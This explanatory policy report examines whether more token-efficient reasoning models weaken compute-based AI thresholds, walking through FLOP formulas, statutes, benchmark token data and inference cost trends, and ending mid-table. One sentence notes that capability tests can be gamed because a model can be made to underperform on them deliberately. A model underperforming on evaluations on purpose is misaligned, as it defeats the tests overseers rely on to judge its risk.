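# Do gains in reasoning token efficiency undermine compute-based AI thresholds?

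## Compute thresholds and reasoning tokens explained

A compute threshold is a legal trigger that applies duties to an AI model, or to the company behind it, when training the model took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The European Union sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. California sets it at 10^26, and New York and Illinois have enacted laws with the same number that begin to apply in 2027. Lawmakers chose this measure because the models that worried them were also the ones that took the most computation to make. Developers have since learned to get the same results with fewer resources. Their models write fewer words of reasoning per answer, cost less to run and need less training. Whether these savings undermine a fixed threshold depends on which saving is meant, and this section introduces the terms and two short formulas needed to tell them apart.

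### Counting operations

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Compute thresholds count the total FLOP used, whereas chip makers quote speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), of the Centre for the Governance of AI, work through an example in *Training Compute Thresholds*. One Nvidia A100 chip, at its rated 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. About 53,000 such chips would need a week to reach 10^25 FLOP. Reaching 10^26 in the same time would take ten times as many. In practice, chips run well below their rated speed, so real clusters need longer.

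Training compute means all the FLOP spent making a model. Most of it has traditionally gone into pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of an enormous body of text. Later stages include fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Inference compute means the FLOP spent running the finished model to produce answers. In both phases the model handles text as tokens, word-pieces that average roughly three-quarters of an English word, and its size is the number of its parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. Two approximations cover most of what follows:

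Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

The 2 is there because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. Training also needs a second pass, backwards through the network, to work out how each parameter should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward one, so training comes to 2 + 4 = 6 operations per parameter per token. The word "active" matters because mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, and only the parameters in that part are used in the arithmetic. The same correction applies to the training formula. Both formulas leave out the computation needed to relate each token to the earlier ones, which becomes noticeable in very long texts.

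Training a model with 100 billion parameters, all of them active, on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold. Running it takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so a 10,000-token answer takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP, and the developer could serve 4.5 billion such answers before inference compute matched training compute. The number of parameters cancels out of this comparison, so inference compute overtakes training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* estimates that the total inference compute of a widely used system can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. Inference doesn't bring the model closer to a threshold, because the thresholds count only training compute.

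Reasoning tokens are the words or parts of words a model writes while working on a problem, before its final answer. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely used model built around them. Developers produce such models through reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning after pre-training that teaches a model to solve problems in steps. A reasoning token takes the same compute to generate as any other token, so a model that writes 20,000 of them before a 500-token answer uses about forty times as much inference compute as one that answers immediately. Token efficiency is how few reasoning tokens a model needs to reach a given score on a given task. Of the two formulas, only the second depends on how many reasoning tokens a model writes.

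### Why regulators chose training compute

In the early 2020s, training compute was the best single predictor of a model's capability. The evidence came from scaling laws, which are curves that researchers fitted to past training runs. For models built in the same way, loss (the average error in predicting unseen text) fell smoothly and predictably as training compute rose. The range of tasks a model could complete grew less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and then scores jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. But the overall trend was clear enough for companies to invest in more compute, and the compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year from 2010.

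Heim and Koessler link compute to risk only indirectly, through three imperfect correlations: compute with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk but still defend its use in law.

The main argument for compute thresholds is that developers can estimate compute before training and outsiders can check it afterwards. A developer planning a training run knows the intended number of parameters and tokens, and can apply the first formula before renting any chips. Companies make such estimates anyway, since a large run costs millions of dollars. After the run, the cloud provider that supplied the chips knows how many ran and for how long, so it can confirm the total without seeing the training data or the model's design. Capability tests offer neither advantage, because they need an at least partly trained model, their results shift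 with small changes in wording, and a developer can deliberately make a model underperform on them.

Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024, and that 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million. They call this estimate rather optimistic. A threshold that high excludes most universities and start-ups. Heim and Koessler also argue that developers can't easily evade a compute threshold, because training with less compute produces a worse model.

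The last argument holds only for a fixed set of methods, and methods improve. Heim and Koessler grant this, but classify such improvement as natural progress rather than circumvention. That distinction seems to offer regulators limited reassurance, because a dangerous model that falls below the threshold escapes the duties whether its developer was evading the law or just doing good engineering.

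They propose using this crude measure only as a first filter. A company whose model crosses the compute threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would determine which safeguards it needs. European law on online platforms already works similarly, requiring a service with 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks it creates, even if it turns out to be harmless. For a first filter, missing a risky model is a more serious error than including a harmless one, because the harmless model only undergoes some unnecessary testing, while the risky one may never be examined further.

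The best-known attack came in the same year from Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she concluded that thresholds as governments had written them were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that the relation between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast. Much of the evidence concerns small models overtaking large ones. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best daily scores among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from an average of about 39% to about 77% in two years. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 easily outperformed Falcon, a model with 180 billion parameters.

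These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look, because training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as parameters. Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. That works out to roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 4 × 10^24 for Falcon, so Falcon is 22 times larger but used only about five times as much training compute. That is still a large difference, and it supports Hooker's point that better data and methods can substitute for compute, but the leaderboard sorted models by size, while the threshold counts FLOP.

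Hooker's other objections do not depend on the leaderboard. Developers can improve a model after training by having it reason step by step, by sampling many answers and keeping the best, or by giving it search tools, and little or none of this adds to training FLOP. The research Hooker cites estimates the gains from some of these techniques at 5 to 20 times. A compute threshold also treats two models with the same training compute as equally risky, even if only one has had safety training. And no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. The only threshold for a specific field was 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold but did not appear markedly more dangerous than its predecessors.

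The two papers disagree less about the facts than their tone suggests. Heim and Koessler complain that Hooker's essay lacks nuance about what a threshold is for, but they accept that compute is a crude proxy and cite the same range of 5 to 20 for improvements after training. They disagree with Hooker about the implications. Heim and Koessler thought such improvements were unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" rivals with orders of magnitude more pre-training, and noted that some techniques work better on larger models, so the ranking of models by compute would roughly hold. They expected any weakening of the proxy to be gradual, while Hooker expected the appropriate threshold to keep changing, so that no fixed number would work.

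Both papers predate o1, so neither could test its forecast against models trained to reason at length. The objection has since become standard. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce rules on AI chips, calls falling compute requirements the most widely discussed structural threat to this kind of governance. It also lists several ways capability can grow that the compute count doesn't capture, including inference compute and distillation, which trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher.

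### The thresholds in law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first threshold. It required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for biological models. As of mid-2024, no developer had officially reported a model above the general threshold. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in 2025, but three states have since written the 10^26 threshold into law.

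| Law | Training compute | Legal effect of crossing the line | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | A presumption, which the provider can rebut, that the model poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. | Adopted 13 June 2024; these duties apply since 2 August 2025 |
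| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | The developer must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Above $500 million in annual revenue, it must also publish and follow a safety framework and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. | Approved 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Much the same duties in the same two tiers, with 72 hours to report an incident. Developers above $500 million must also file a disclosure statement with the state. | Amendment signed 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
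| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | More than 10^26 operations | Much the same duties in the same two tiers, with 72 hours to report an incident. Developers above $500 million must also file a disclosure statement and pay for a yearly independent audit. | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, with the safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

So in December 2026 only the European and Californian thresholds bind anyone.

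The European threshold is the less rigid of the two. Under Article 51 of the Act, a model belongs in the strict category if it has "high impact capabilities", and passing 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that it does. Article 52 allows the provider to argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also place a model in the category on other grounds, such as its users, its data or its tested abilities, even if it is below the threshold. The Commission may amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

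The American statutes have no such alternatives to the compute threshold. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 operations. The law covers a developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past that threshold, which is workable only because the total can be estimated in advance. A covered developer's duties then depend on its revenue. A firm with $10 billion in revenue and a model trained using 9 × 10^25 operations has no duties under the frontier provisions, while a small firm with a model just above the threshold has the lighter set of duties.

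The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat California's definition almost word for word, including its rule on which stages of training to count, which reasoning models make somewhat harder to apply. New York's original text also used compute to define large developers, but the amendment replaced that test with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Illinois added the yearly audit and is the first state to require one, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three statutes as a de facto national standard because developers release the same models nationwide. If 10^26 is the wrong threshold,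 the error affects all three states.

### The relative and the absolute job

A threshold can be meant to identify either the most capable models of the day (a relative purpose) or every model above a fixed level of dangerous capability, however many better models exist by then (an absolute purpose). In 2024 the two purposes looked much alike, because the most capable models were also the most likely to be newly dangerous. As the technology advances, the two purposes pick out different sets of models.

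The statutes lean towards the relative job of tracking the frontier. California's findings mention this aim and the risks from "the very most advanced artificial intelligence systems", while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. Each year, starting by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition so that it still fits frontier models. It must aim for simple tests that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify, criteria close to Heim and Koessler's list of the advantages of compute. The EU also defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which Heim and Koessler interpret as a group that changes over time. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a defence of the policy from the GPT-4 era, likewise argues for watching the most advanced models and using compute to find them,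 because the leading language models have consistently been those with the most training compute.

However, the laws describe harms in absolute terms. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model that can give expert help with a biological weapon does not become safer when a better model comes out. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk in the future, and that this may call for further legislation.

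Efficiency gains affect the threshold's two jobs differently. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to reach, and better methods cut the requirement to 10^25. A threshold of 10^26 no longer does the absolute job, because developers can build the dangerous model with a tenth of that compute. The threshold would have to fall tenfold to cover such models, and many more companies would then come under it. The original threshold may still do the relative job. If the leading developers use the compute they save for even larger runs, the most advanced models will remain above 10^26 and the threshold will still cover them.

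A fixed threshold can even become too low to single out the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler put the frontier in mid-2024 between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, which placed the European threshold at the frontier and the American one just above it. If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the frontier will rise tenfold in about 20 months, even if efficiency doesn't change. A legislature that wants to track the best models therefore has a reason to raise its threshold, while one that wants to track a fixed level of danger has a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler note that better algorithms can support either change, because they make a given capability cheaper and bring it within reach of more small developers.

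A threshold fails at the relative job when a model near the top of current capability rankings was trained with less compute than the threshold. That requires its developer to reach the frontier with less training compute than its rivals, so an efficiency gain that every developer shares would not cause it. The relevant figure for the absolute job is therefore how quickly the training compute needed for a given capability falls, while for the relative job it is how far a ranking of current models by training compute differs from a ranking by capability.

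## What using fewer reasoning tokens changes

Shorter reasoning saves inference compute, which doesn't count toward the thresholds. But shorter reasoning can still change what a model achieves in practice, because that depends partly on how many tokens its users can afford.

### Four savings that look alike

Token efficiency compares how many reasoning tokens models use to reach the same score. If two models both solve 60% of a set of problems, one with 5,000 reasoning tokens per problem and the other with 20,000, the first is four times as token-efficient on that set. The ratio may be quite different at a score of 80% or on other problems. Turning down a model's effort setting doesn't count as a gain in token efficiency if the score drops too.

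Published figures usually count output tokens, meaning the reasoning plus the final answer, since developers charge for both. When the reasoning uses tens of thousands of tokens, the answer is a small part of the total. Developers also split text into tokens in different ways, so small differences between companies' token counts mean little.

Leaving aside the cost of reading the question, the price of an answer has three factors:

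Price per answer = tokens per answer × FLOP per token × price per FLOP

Token efficiency concerns the number of tokens. The advertised price per token combines the other two factors and is a poor guide to the total cost. *Token-to-Work Efficiency Only Works When You Decide What Counts as Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a test by researchers at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Microsoft in which the model with the lower price per token cost more overall in 32% of cases.

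FLOP per token falls when a developer builds a smaller model, or one that uses fewer of its parameters for each token. Tokens can also get cheaper without any reduction in arithmetic. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), an essay by the research organisation Epoch AI, lists several techniques that reduce the cost of a token. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. This keeps the chips busier but does not reduce the large model's arithmetic. Sparse attention does reduce the arithmetic, because the model compares each token with only some of the earlier ones.

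| What falls | Inference compute per answer | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | Falls in proportion | No change |
| Price per FLOP, through cheaper chips or thinner margins | No change | No change |
| FLOP per token, through fewer active parameters | Falls in proportion | Falls too, if the amount of training data stays the same |
| Training compute needed for a given capability | Depends on the method | Falls |

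Only a fall in active parameters or in training compute itself can put a new model below a threshold that its predecessor exceeded, though people often describe all four changes as AI "getting more efficient".

### How models learn to be brief

Reasoning training usually rewards a model for reaching a correct final answer. If the reward ignores length, solutions tend to grow during training, because extra checking sometimes catches a mistake and doesn't lower the reward. Suppose instead that a correct answer earns 1 point and a length penalty subtracts 0.01 points for every 1,000 tokens. A correct solution then earns 0.80 points if it uses 20,000 tokens and 0.95 if it uses 5,000. Training pushes the model towards the shorter solution unless the longer one is correct more than 15 percentage points more often.

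Under a steep length penalty, the model learns to give up early on hard problems. One remedy is to compare lengths only among correct solutions to the same problem, so that a short wrong answer never scores higher than a long correct one.

Developers can also fine-tune a model on its own short solutions. They have the model attempt each problem many times and keep only the shortest correct solution. Either method can make reasoning much shorter from one version of a model to the next. Epoch AI gives the example of Anthropic, which made Claude's reasoning substantially less verbose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.

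To create an effort setting, a developer can include the desired level in the prompt during reinforcement learning and vary the penalty accordingly. The finished model uses the same parameters at every level, so it has a single training compute total. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $0.82 per task at low effort and $3.26 at maximum effort. The model's status under a training threshold is the same at every level, despite this fourfold difference in running cost. Models can also learn to use few tokens on easy questions and many on hard ones without an effort setting.

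A model can also use fewer tokens if its network is stronger. It makes one pass through the network for each token, so if each pass accomplishes more, the model needs fewer written steps. Epoch AI notes that the amount of reasoning a model can do in a single pass appears to be growing exponentially. This growth does not seem to come from reinforcement learning, and it may require larger models. If so, developers are achieving some of their token savings by using more training compute, which moves a model closer to a threshold.

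Epoch AI's data on response length partly fit this idea. GPT-4.5, a very large OpenAI model without reasoning training, scored 69% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, using 919 tokens per question. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini scored 62% using 1,857. On competition mathematics, o1-mini scored higher than GPT-4.5, 47% to 38%, but used five times as many tokens. Model size seems to replace written steps better on questions that depend on knowledge than on those that need a long calculation.

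Teaching brevity also takes training compute of its own, which the laws count in ways that a later section examines.

### Tokens used for the same score

The largest current comparison of token use comes from the Intelligence Index, a weighted set of about ten benchmarks that includes programming, scientific problems and long office projects. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* defines the measure as the weighted average number of output tokens used per task. The table lists it alongside Epoch AI's figures for individual benchmarks.

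| Task | Longer reasoning | Shorter reasoning | Scores | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, tokens per task, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1: 78,000 | GPT-6 Astra: 27,000 | Both 53 | Artificial Analysis |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics, total tokens | o4-mini at high effort, April 2025: 43 million | GPT-5.2 at low effort, December 2025: 5 million | Both about 27% | Epoch AI |
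| GPQA Diamond, tokens per question | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, February 2025: 13,013 | o1 at high effort, December 2024: 6,358 | Both 77% | Epoch AI |
| MATH level 5, competition problems, tokens per problem | o1 at high effort, December 2024: 4,133 | o3 at high effort, April 2025: 3,219 | 95% and 98% | Epoch AI |

At the same score, Astra and Fable differ nearly threefold in token use. The difference in cost is smaller, $3.26 per task against $7.63. Neither company publishes its model's number of active parameters, so the difference in FLOP could be larger or smaller than either of these.

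The FrontierMath comparison shows why the parameters matter. Token use fell by a factor of 8.6 in eight months, but Epoch AI estimates that cost fell only about threefold, because a token from GPT-5.2 costs nearly three times as much as one from o4-mini. If the higher price reflects a larger model, as seems likely, most of the apparent gain came from doing more arithmetic per token. A threefold fall in eight months corresponds to about fivefold in a year, which is still fast, but the comparison covers only one pair of models on one benchmark.

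Successive models from one developer give a cleaner comparison. On the programming tasks in Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, OpenAI's Astra used a third as many tokens as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored 62 to Sol's 55. OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much per token for Astra, so each task should have cost about 17% less, but it cost about 15% more. Presumably the mix of tokens changed, since developers charge far less for input that a model has already processed than for new output. Two small Gemini models that Google released as previews in September 2025 used 24% and 50% fewer output tokens than their predecessors to run the index, according to Artificial Analysis, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

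Some of this brevity may have reduced quality. On GDPval, a test built from economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations, Astra took 24 turns per task compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its rating was about 45 points lower. It also scored slightly lower on one of the three programming tests. Artificial Analysis did not establish that the shorter work caused the worse results, but a developer that optimises for brevity can easily lose some thoroughness without any change in the headline score.

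Progress was uneven in the earlier data too. Between o1 and o3, tokens per problem fell by 22% on MATH level 5 while the score rose, which is a clear efficiency gain. On GPQA Diamond, o3 used 20% more tokens than o1 and scored 82% instead of 77%. Efficiency could have risen, fallen, or stayed the same while the extra tokens raised the score, and two data points aren't enough to tell which.

### The price of a fixed score

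Most research on falling inference costs measures them in dollars, which combines savings from token efficiency with all other savings. The largest estimates come from prices per token. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price per token of models reaching a given score had fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. For models matching GPT-4 on science questions, it fell 40-fold a year. These figures don't account for how many tokens a model writes, which became a serious omission once reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI now calls them less than ideal evidence for that reason.

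Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, corrected for this by pricing whole benchmark runs. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, using data from April 2024 to November 2025. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, they estimated that the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics. Their estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, is 4.7-fold a year, but it is based on only 13 data points and has a 90% interval from 0.7 to 32, so the cost may not have fallen at all.

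To separate the effect of better methods from those of cheaper chips and stronger competition, they looked at open-weight models, which sell at close to the cost of running them because any company can download and host them. They also divided out the yearly improvement in hardware performance per dollar. The remaining gain was about threefold a year, which they attribute to algorithmic progress in inference.

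That threefold figure is the closest published figure to an annual rate of savings from shorter reasoning, but it also includes savings from smaller models, sparser models and distillation. It also holds only for the best-priced models. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model with a GPQA Diamond score, the adjusted factor was 0.85, which means no detectable fall. They suggest that developers of the other models had different goals, such as speed. The lowest price for a given score clearly fell, but the typical model may not have become any cheaper for its score.

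Costs fell fastest for the highest scores. On GPQA Diamond, the price of a score in the top band fell 31-fold a year, compared with only 1.7-fold in the lowest band. This is worrying for a regulator concerned about a fixed level of danger, because the newest capabilities become affordable most quickly. More recently, Roodman and Bye, writing for Epoch AI in September 2026, estimated a 13-fold fall in the price of AI in a year.

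### Longer tasks and growing totals

Over the same period, the average number of tokens used per GPQA Diamond question rose 35-fold, from 216 for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 7,607 for o3 in April 2025. The share of correct answers rose from 31% to 82%. The increase in tokens is much larger than any efficiency gain between one reasoning model and the next.

Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern in costs. While the price of a fixed score fell, the cost of running the best model of the day on their three benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. Both trends can hold at once. In their example, inference prices fall tenfold but a small improvement takes 100 times as much inference, so the best available result costs ten times as much as before.

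Since then, tasks have become longer. An agent, a model that works through a job by calling tools and reading the results, takes many turns where a chatbot takes one. A talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* gives a range of 20 to 100 turns per task. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, report that long agent sessions now dominate the traffic that companies serve. Benchmarks have also moved to longer tasks. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its index because models had saturated it, and added simulated office projects that span several weeks and include thousands of source files. Astra's 27,000 tokens per task are therefore few for a current frontier model, but still several times what o3 used on a science question.

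Spending is growing too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* include an estimate that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently doubled about every month. The publisher O'Reilly cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that in 2026 organisations will for the first time spend more on running models than on training them, about $23 billion against $19 billion. *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026) contrasts the growth in token volume with the availability of mid-tier models that deliver 90% of a flagship's capability at a sixth of the cost.

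Using fewer tokens per answer may be part of the reason for the growth in inference compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) compares inference to coal in nineteenth-century Britain, where more efficient engines led to more coal being burned, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. On that view, when each answer takes fewer tokens, people ask for more answers and set models harder problems, so total inference compute rises.

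### What a fixed budget buys

Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model described earlier, trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, needs 20,000 tokens to answer a certain kind of question. The developer then finds a way to get equally good answers from 5,000 tokens.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Inference compute per answer | 4 × 10^15 FLOP | 10^15 FLOP |
| Answers from a daily budget of 10^21 FLOP | 250,000 | 1,000,000 |
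| Training compute under the law | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 9 × 10^24 FLOP |

The daily budget corresponds to a small installation of about 37 A100 chips running at their rated speed. The table slightly understates the saving because the simple formula omits the work of relating each token to the earlier ones. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give this extra compute per token as 2 × layers × width × preceding tokens. A model of this size might have 80 layers, each 10,240 numbers wide. This would add about 8% to the compute for the long answer and 2% to that for the short one, raising the saving from fourfold to about 4.2-fold.

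The training figure stays the same only if the developer achieved the saving without much further training. If training the model to use fewer reasoning tokens took more than 10^24 FLOP of counted compute, the total would pass 10^25, and the law would cover the more efficient model but not the original.

The developer can use the saving in three ways. The first is to spend a quarter as much on the same number of answers of the same quality. This makes the model more profitable and lets poorer users afford it, but each answer is no more dangerous than before.

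The developer can instead keep using 20,000 tokens per question and aim for a higher score. Scores tend to rise by roughly the same amount each time a developer multiplies inference compute by a given factor. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated this amount from a chart that OpenAI published with o1. On a mathematics competition, 100 times as much inference raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, or 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, a fourfold gain in token efficiency would add about 18 points if the developer used the same number of tokens. The estimate is very rough. OpenAI's chart had no numbers on its horizontal axis, and Epoch AI warns against drawing firm conclusions from it. A model trained to use fewer tokens may also gain less from extra tokens than o1 did. But even half that gain would noticeably improve capability without changing total training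 compute.

The remaining possibility is to run more copies or serve more users on the same chips. The budget in the example covers 5 billion tokens a day. An agent that takes 50 turns per task and writes 20,000 tokens per turn uses a million tokens, so the chips can complete 5,000 tasks a day, ignoring the compute needed to reread earlier turns. At 5,000 tokens per turn, they can complete 20,000 tasks. Most users just get a cheaper service, but someone using a downloaded model to probe networks for weaknesses can make four times as many attempts on the same hardware. This gain adds to other improvements. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimate that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

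None of these uses changes the 9 × 10^24 FLOP that the law counts. The higher score matters most for a threshold. A legislature that set 10^25 FLOP as the level where dangerous capability begins was relying on observations of models that used a certain amount of compute for reasoning, or none. If a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP can later do with the same reasoning compute what used to take a larger model, the threshold is too high to mark where dangerous capability begins, even though nobody has trained a new model. Lower costs and additional copies instead affect how widely people can use a capability that already exists. A training threshold was never a good measure of that, regardless of how efficiently models reason.

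Token efficiency can also directly reduce the training compute counted toward a threshold. In reasoning training, the model generates very large numbers of trial solutions, and shorter solutions take fewer FLOP to generate. A developer with a concise model can therefore run the same number of trials with less compute. The size of the reduction depends on the share of total training compute used for reasoning training, which developers rarely publish.

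### Whether the ranking survives

When every developer shares a gain in token efficiency, a compute threshold still distinguishes more capable models from less capable ones as well as it did before only if the gain leaves their ranking unchanged. Suppose better methods let every model do with 5,000 tokens what used to take 20,000. The new ranking at 5,000 tokens is then the old ranking at 20,000, which matches the old ranking at 5,000 only if no model overtakes another between those two budgets.

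Models can overtake each other as token budgets grow. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4.5 scored 38% on competition mathematics with about 1,600 tokens per problem, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 22% with about 1,400 tokens and no extended thinking. With extended thinking, which GPT-4.5 lacked, Claude scored 58% using about 27,000 tokens. GPT-4.5 therefore ranks first only when both models are limited to short answers. If reasoning comes to need fewer tokens across all models, this favours models that make good use of long reasoning over those that owe their strength to pre-training. The favoured models are not necessarily the ones with the most training compute.

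The gains aren't equal in practice either, as the difference between Astra and Fable shows. But a threshold doesn't have to rank the leading models correctly. If both are above 10^26 FLOP, which one is more concise makes no legal difference. Token efficiency could lift a model from below the threshold to near the top only if its developer had a large advantage in brevity that bigger rivals could not copy.

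In September 2026 there was little sign of such an advantage. Artificial Analysis found that Astra was more token-efficient than almost every other model near the top of its index. Astra, Fable 5.1, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made up the frontier of score against tokens, and all four come from companies with enormous computing budgets (OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google). Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, did reach the frontier of score against cost per task, which suggests that it competes through cheaper tokens rather than fewer. The largest developers seem to be good at making models that use few tokens, perhaps because stronger networks need fewer written steps. To that extent, token efficiency reinforces the ranking by training compute.

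A smaller developer can also accept a less efficient model and let it reason for much longer. Caparelli Piochi argues in *The Inference Gap* that models trained below the thresholds can match frontier models this way. Any general fall in the cost of reasoning makes this approach cheaper, but how well it can work depends on how much training a given amount of inference can replace.

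## Trading training compute for inference compute

AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system that DeepMind built in 2017, shows how much inference compute can add to a model that has finished training. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) reports that its neural network had an Elo rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional, when it chose moves without looking ahead. With no additional training compute, the same network was rated 5,185 when it guided a search through possible continuations. The best human players are rated in the low 3,000s.

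Language models have a weaker version of the same property. A model trained with less compute can match one trained with more if it does enough extra computation on each question, though the amount needed varies greatly by question.

### Ways to use more inference

A model can reason for longer in a single attempt, which lets it notice a mistake and try another method. It can also make many separate attempts at the same question. Search combines the two by scoring partial solutions and extending only the promising ones. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that the best mix depends on the model's ability and the difficulty of the task.

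The arithmetic of repeated attempts is simple. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 5% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt has a 64% chance of at least one right answer in 20 attempts, and a more than 99% chance in 100 attempts. So 20 attempts by this model are as likely to contain a right answer as one attempt by a model that succeeds 64% of the time.

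But the system still has to pick the right answer from among the wrong ones. This is easy if a computer can run each candidate program against a set of tests. Otherwise the system has to take the most common answer or ask another model to judge, and either method can select a wrong answer even when the system has generated a right one.

### Measured exchange rates

In 2023, before reasoning models existed, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI studied five techniques for trading training compute against inference compute, including repeated sampling, tree search and step-by-step reasoning. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats their rule of thumb that each technique can reduce one kind of compute by about a factor of ten if the other increases by somewhat more than a factor of ten. Combining techniques could bring the reduction to a factor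 of 100 or 1,000, but rarely more, because many of them work in the same way.

They made an exception for tasks where answers are easy to check and failed attempts do no harm, such as writing a program that must pass automatic tests. For these tasks, they estimated that a millionfold increase in inference compute could replace a thousandfold increase in training compute. This is a worse rate, since replacing each tenfold increase in training compute takes a hundredfold increase in inference compute, but it holds over a much longer range.

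Epoch AI's more recent *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about ten times as much pre-training to match o1 on mathematics and science benchmarks. For Anthropic's Claude models, where the comparison is more speculative, the total gain was similar, and about half of it (on a logarithmic scale) came from longer thinking rather than from reasoning training. The longer thinking used 10 to 20 times as many output tokens and raised scores about as much as a roughly threefold increase in pre-training would have.

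*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. Ruiloba Portilla wrote it during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The post groups models by estimated training compute and compares how many tokens the best-scoring models in each group needed for a given result. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens for the whole benchmark, and those trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. The post describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but its figures give a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

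| Comparison | Extra inference | Training compute it replaces | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One technique, most tasks | Somewhat more than 10× | About 10× | Villalobos and Atkinson |
| Sampling many programs, AlphaCode | About 30× | About 10× | Villalobos and Atkinson |
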